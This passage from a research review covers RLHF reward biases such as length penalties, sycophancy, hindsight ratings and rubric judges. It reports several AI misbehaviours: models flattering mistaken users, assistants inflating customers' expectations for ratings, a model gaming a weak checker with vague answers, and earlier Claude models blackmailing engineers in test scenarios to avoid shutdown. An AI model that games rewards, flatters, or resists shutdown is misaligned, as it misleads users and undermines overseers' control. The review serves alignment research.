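With the penalty at λ = 8, the model was significantly less accurate on open questions, more confident and worse calibrated. RLHF without the penalty left accuracy and calibration almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this and judged the penalty a success. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

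Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for this effect, in which correcting one bias redirects training towards another. They think the penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already score lower, and so encouraged the model to sound sure. Their evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than their evidence for this explanation. Between no penalty and λ = 8, average confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the extra overconfidence came from additional errors. They also didn't test whether stated confidence influenced the reward more after the penalty was applied, and they used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

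Sycophancy didn't change significantly in this experiment, but a length penalty could plausibly increase it by favouring shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to Reddit users whom the forum had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post.

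### Why a fixed test can't identify a cure

Developers often check a bias correction by running the reward model on a fixed set of answers, called the audit distribution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on such a set can reliably show whether the correction removed the bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the testers know the real quality of every answer.

Their proof uses a simplified reward model that adds up three features of an answer, which can stand for length, confident tone and true quality. The correction removes length from the sum. The three features are unrelated in the test answers, but in the starting model's answers length has a correlation of $\rho_c$ with confidence and $\rho_q$ with quality. If the features are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated, then removing length changes the trained model's averages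 by

$$\text{change in confidence} = -\beta\rho_c, \qquad \text{change in quality} = -\beta\rho_q.$$

For example, if the starting model's longer answers contain more hedging, $\rho_c$ is negative, and removing the reward for length makes the trained model more confident. The table shows the proof adapted to four possible starting models.

| $\rho_c$ | $\rho_q$ | Confidence after the correction | Quality after the correction | Outcome |
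|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Unchanged | Higher | Bias cured |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | Higher | Higher | Improvement with a new bias |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | Higher | Lower | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | Unchanged | Lower | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test answers are identical in every row, so any test based on them gives the same result each time. The outcomes differ only because the starting models differ.

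The proof shows that this can happen but not how often it does. It also requires test answers that differ from the starting model's own. If a developer tests on the starting model's answers and knows β, they can reweight those answers to estimate the effect of training. This estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

Ranking tests also can't detect changes in the size of the gaps between scores. A correction that halves every gap leaves the ranking intact but has the same effect as halving β. In the earlier example with a 60–40 preference for endorsement, this would lower the endorsement rate from 96% to 76% at β = 10. The developer might think the bias had shrunk, although the reward model still ranks endorsement higher just as consistently.

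To find out whether a correction worked, a developer has to compare a model trained with it to one trained without it. The correction succeeded if true quality improved and no other unwanted feature changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this evidence is sufficient, though the proof follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. They recommend best-of-N or a short training run with at least two different starting models, while tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. Even then, the result covers only the features someone measured, so a developer who tracked these three could still miss another change, such as the model mentioning goblins more often.

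### How well have published remedies done?

None of the 30 published remedies that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed had all of this evidence. Five lowered quality in at least one setting. Twelve improved quality, but not all the relevant side effects were measured. For the other thirteen, nobody had isolated the effect on the quality of a policy's answers. This doesn't mean the remedies failed. In one study, human judges preferred a model trained with a length correction 57% of the time, with each tie counted as half a win. The standard is also strict, since a change in any other unwanted feature counts against a remedy even if the model improves overall.

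Lamparth and colleagues found two of the five failures when they tested the remedies. Fein's length correction made AllenAI's model worse at selecting answers. The other failure involved a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates how reward changes with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04.

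But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. Within each prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The accuracy of the selected maths answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with AllenAI's reward model and changed by less than one percentage point with the other four.

Changing the preference data carries similar risks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing datasets so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated in cases where the user needs correcting, but they haven't tested this. Other researchers balanced one dataset by answer length, which removed useful information along with the bias and cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance.

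### Changing the judge

Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to human preferences, and they see this as support for training on feedback from explicit rules or other models. But AI judges can introduce the same pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by giving an AI judge rubrics based on desirable values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony.

For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. A different model wrote the rubrics from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony still included an instruction for the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

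After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to favour these values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the models trained on the opposite rubrics. The difference averaged 2.95 percentage points and was in the same direction for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points, and 3.97 for social harmony. The average difference had grown from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500, so longer training might have increased it further.

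The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to produce this effect. When they picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens by accident.

A neutral judge produced a sycophancy rate of 37.89%. Emphasising the chosen values raised it by about 2 points, and emphasising their opposites lowered it by only 1. Avoiding a bad rubric can prevent additional bias, but these results give little reason to think changing the rubric's values would remove most of a model's existing sycophancy.

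### Waiting for the consequences

People usually rate advice before they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that simulates the outcome before the advice is rated. A simulated customer talks to an assistant and decides what to buy. The customer rates the advice only after a language model has predicted the outcome, such as whether a television has the resolution the customer needs.

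An assistant that is rated immediately can gain points by raising the customer's expectations. If the customer rates it after seeing a simulated outcome instead, a false claim doesn't improve the outcome they see. The simulation can contain errors, but the assistant can't gain points by distorting it if the predicted outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. They gave a score of −1 when the user's choice didn't meet their need and 0 when the user chose nothing. A suitable choice scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television cost $600 and the user bought a suitable one for $800, the choice would score 0.75.

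In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but pushed the real value of their choices below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight ratings raised both. The hindsight-trained model also improved on general tests of hallucination, sycophancy and privacy, although its fine-tuning covered only shopping. In a study with human participants, hindsight training also led to better choices and higher satisfaction.

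These results are encouraging, but the assistants were small (7 or 8 billion parameters), and the training ratings came from another language model. Shopping also suits the method, because a table of product features shows whether a purchase met the customer's need. A model simulating the results of advice about a quarrel would have to predict the other person's reaction from one side of the story. In real life, someone who is told not to apologise may never learn what an apology would have achieved.

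### Checking the answer directly

If a program marks answers accurately, the reward doesn't depend on a rater's preferences, and a model gets no reward for agreeing with a mistaken user. In the control experiment from the study of models that mislead people, rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy. A developer could train against sycophancy in the same way, by adding a user's wrong answer to a maths problem and marking the model's reply automatically.

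Rewarding answers that pass an automatic check works only where a program can recognise a right answer, which excludes most personal advice. It also rewards guessing unless wrong answers lose points, so it can reduce sycophancy without improving calibration.

If a language model does the checking instead, its mistakes become part of the reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a weak model checked answers against a rubric during training. A panel of stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak model newly credited early in training, and 65% of those it newly credited later. The model being trained had learned to get credit for partial or vague answers.

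### Teaching principles

Another approach is to teach a model reasons for good behaviour that it can apply in situations its training didn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, though on a different problem from sycophancy. Earlier models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down.

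The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour in the fictional tests fell to about zero, even though those tests put the model itself in the dilemma. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test score would have overestimated its benefit.

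Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses lowered the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, while adding ethical reasoning to the same responses lowered it to 3%. It also reports that about 3 million tokens of advice on dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of the research, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

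This is good evidence that some training carries over to unfamiliar situations, but blackmail is much more clearly wrong than flattery. A model can learn never to blackmail anyone, but to avoid sycophancy it has to judge each time whether it should agree with the user. To test the approach on sycophancy, researchers would need to measure whether a model trained on ethical advice corrects mistaken users more often without becoming needlessly critical of those who are right.

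The effect may also weaken as training continues. In related work on AI agents that design alignment training, Anthropic says it didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If that training rewards user approval, it could bring back some of the sycophancy.
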